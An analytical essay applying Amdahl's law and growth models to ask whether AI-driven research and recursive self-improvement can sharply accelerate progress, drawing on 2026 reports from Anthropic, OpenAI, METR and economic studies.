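Suppose a project takes ten months, eight for analysis and programming and two for an experiment. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, it takes 0.8 months, the project takes 2.8 months, and the whole is 3.6 times as fast. If the first part takes no time at all, the project still takes two months, so it can never be more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

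overall speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/s)

Here q is the share of the original time taken by steps that stay slow, and s is the speed-up of everything else.

| Share that stays slow | Other steps 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. Even with unlimited AI effort, this is possible only if the steps that AI can't speed up take at most 10% of the original time. Many fields, as they now work, would exceed that limit. For example, a drug trial that follows patients for two years takes at least two years, however quickly a computer analyses the results.

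MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress overall is an average across fields, so the slowest ones can't hold it back completely. Mathematics, computer science and theoretical economics need few experiments. This reply works for separate fields, but not for the steps of a single project. Suppose 30% of all research becomes 30 times as fast and the rest doesn't change. If that 30% consists of whole fields, average progress is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7, or 9.7 times as fast. If it consists of 30% of the work in every project, each project is only 1.4 times as fast. The 9.7 figure also assumes that a great deal of extra progress in mathematics makes up for none in medicine, which isn't true for patients.

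Their better reply is that researchers would change how they work, with AI systems designing better experiments, extracting more from the data and replacing some experiments with simulations. Amdahl's law assumes that the steps stay the same, so it gives the limit for today's way of doing research. Nobody knows how far choosing better experiments could raise that limit, and the answer probably differs a lot between fields such as chemistry and clinical medicine.

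AI research has slow steps too. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one model splits an AI program into two parts whose computing costs add up, so that its overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start with an efficiency of 2, A is 1. Raising A₂ to 20 brings A to 1.8, and no improvement in A₂ can bring it above 2. AI systems that are good at improving only the second part would therefore cause a spurt of progress that soon stalls. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its efficiency by using them fully.

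Computing power can also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, compared with about 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to use it, and progress from algorithms would eventually stop if training budgets stopped growing.

### A limit on how short each round can get

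Improvements to AI come in rounds, because a system has to be designed and trained before it can help develop the next system. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an ideal case in 1985, in which AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

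If no round can take less than six months, speed instead grows eightfold in the first three and a half years and then fourfold every year. On a logarithmic scale, the line bends upwards and then becomes straight again, with a steeper slope. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, growth can become infinite only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. He thinks this is very unlikely, since training runs take weeks or months and new chipmaking machines can take decades.

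Eth and Davidson agree that training time would delay an explosion but doubt that it would prevent one. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use a factor of three to shorten each training run and the remaining factor of ten to make the model better. Their argument holds only if developers keep making that trade.

Growth could still be very fast even with a limit on the length of rounds. In Ord's example, AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so each year brings a decade of progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, and progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. So neither a steeper line on a logarithmic chart nor a straight one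 reliably shows whether progress is self-amplifying.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies are the first place to look for an effect, because they have the best models and use them heavily in their own research. Almost all the figures on this effect come from the companies themselves or from surveys of people who use the models.

| Measure | Change | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
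| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from Claude, as estimated by Anthropic staff | About 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from AI, as estimated by technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold | Survey by METR |
| Anthropic's AI research as a whole | "Significantly faster", but less than 2-fold | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", February to August 2026 | Under 1% to 26% | Anthropic, with ratings by its own models |

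The gains get smaller as the measure gets closer to finished research. The last speed-up comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company does not yet believe its research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The 26% figure, from an index Anthropic published in September, doesn't contradict this because it measures who directs the work, and a model can lead a project that people would have finished in about the same time.

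Code review is one reason for the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Machines may also take over some of the checking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later. But rerunning someone else's code is easier than judging whether the study was well designed.

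Surveys of this kind have a poor record. In one 2025 study, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. But METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that research will speed up substantially well before AI does all of it.

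### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure AI ability by the ECI. For that to happen, a gain of one ECI point has to lead to enough extra research to produce at least one more point.

Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

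1. The return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, so they set this at ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.
2. The percentage increase in research effort from one more ECI point. This is the unknown.
3. The gain in ECI from better algorithms. Data on training compute suggest that a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points, which makes this factor 6.5.

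The second quantity, the increase in research effort per point, must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that brought no clear gain in productivity. If researchers now work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the increase is only 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high and conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

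The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate raises the first quantity to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9%. The Risk Report's figure, however, supports the conclusion. A twofold speed-up over 16 points is only 4% per point, below both thresholds, and it measures research as a whole, which is closer to what the condition requires.

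Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the whole twofold gain came with the last five points, it would be 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve, and they cite two figures that fit this expectation. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures are self-reported, and the second measures how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much it benefits.

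Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not reach most of human knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI programs from the broad ones that are useful elsewhere. Computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, and AI systems learn well from such checks. Progress could accelerate dramatically in programming and mathematics but stay close to its usual pace in biology or economics, where checking an answer can take years.

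### Software releases and 722 manuscripts

Software outside the AI companies shows the same gap between activity and results. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

Under Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases became 1.3 times as frequent, coding was about 36% of the work behind a release. Instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56%. This rough estimate treats coding activity as a measure of coding speed and uses the study's highest figure, so the true share could be quite different. Developers may also use the extra code to improve each release, which a count of releases would miss.

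Mathematics should be easier to speed up, because it needs no laboratories and a computer can check a proof. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof removes most doubt about whether an argument is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is worth knowing. Mathematicians do this by reading, and they read no faster than before. The number 722 is also a count of papers and has the same weakness as every other such count. A better sign of faster progress would be a lasting rise in the number of long-standing problems that mathematicians accept as solved, well above the ten or twenty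 a decade on the list Kang and colleagues used.
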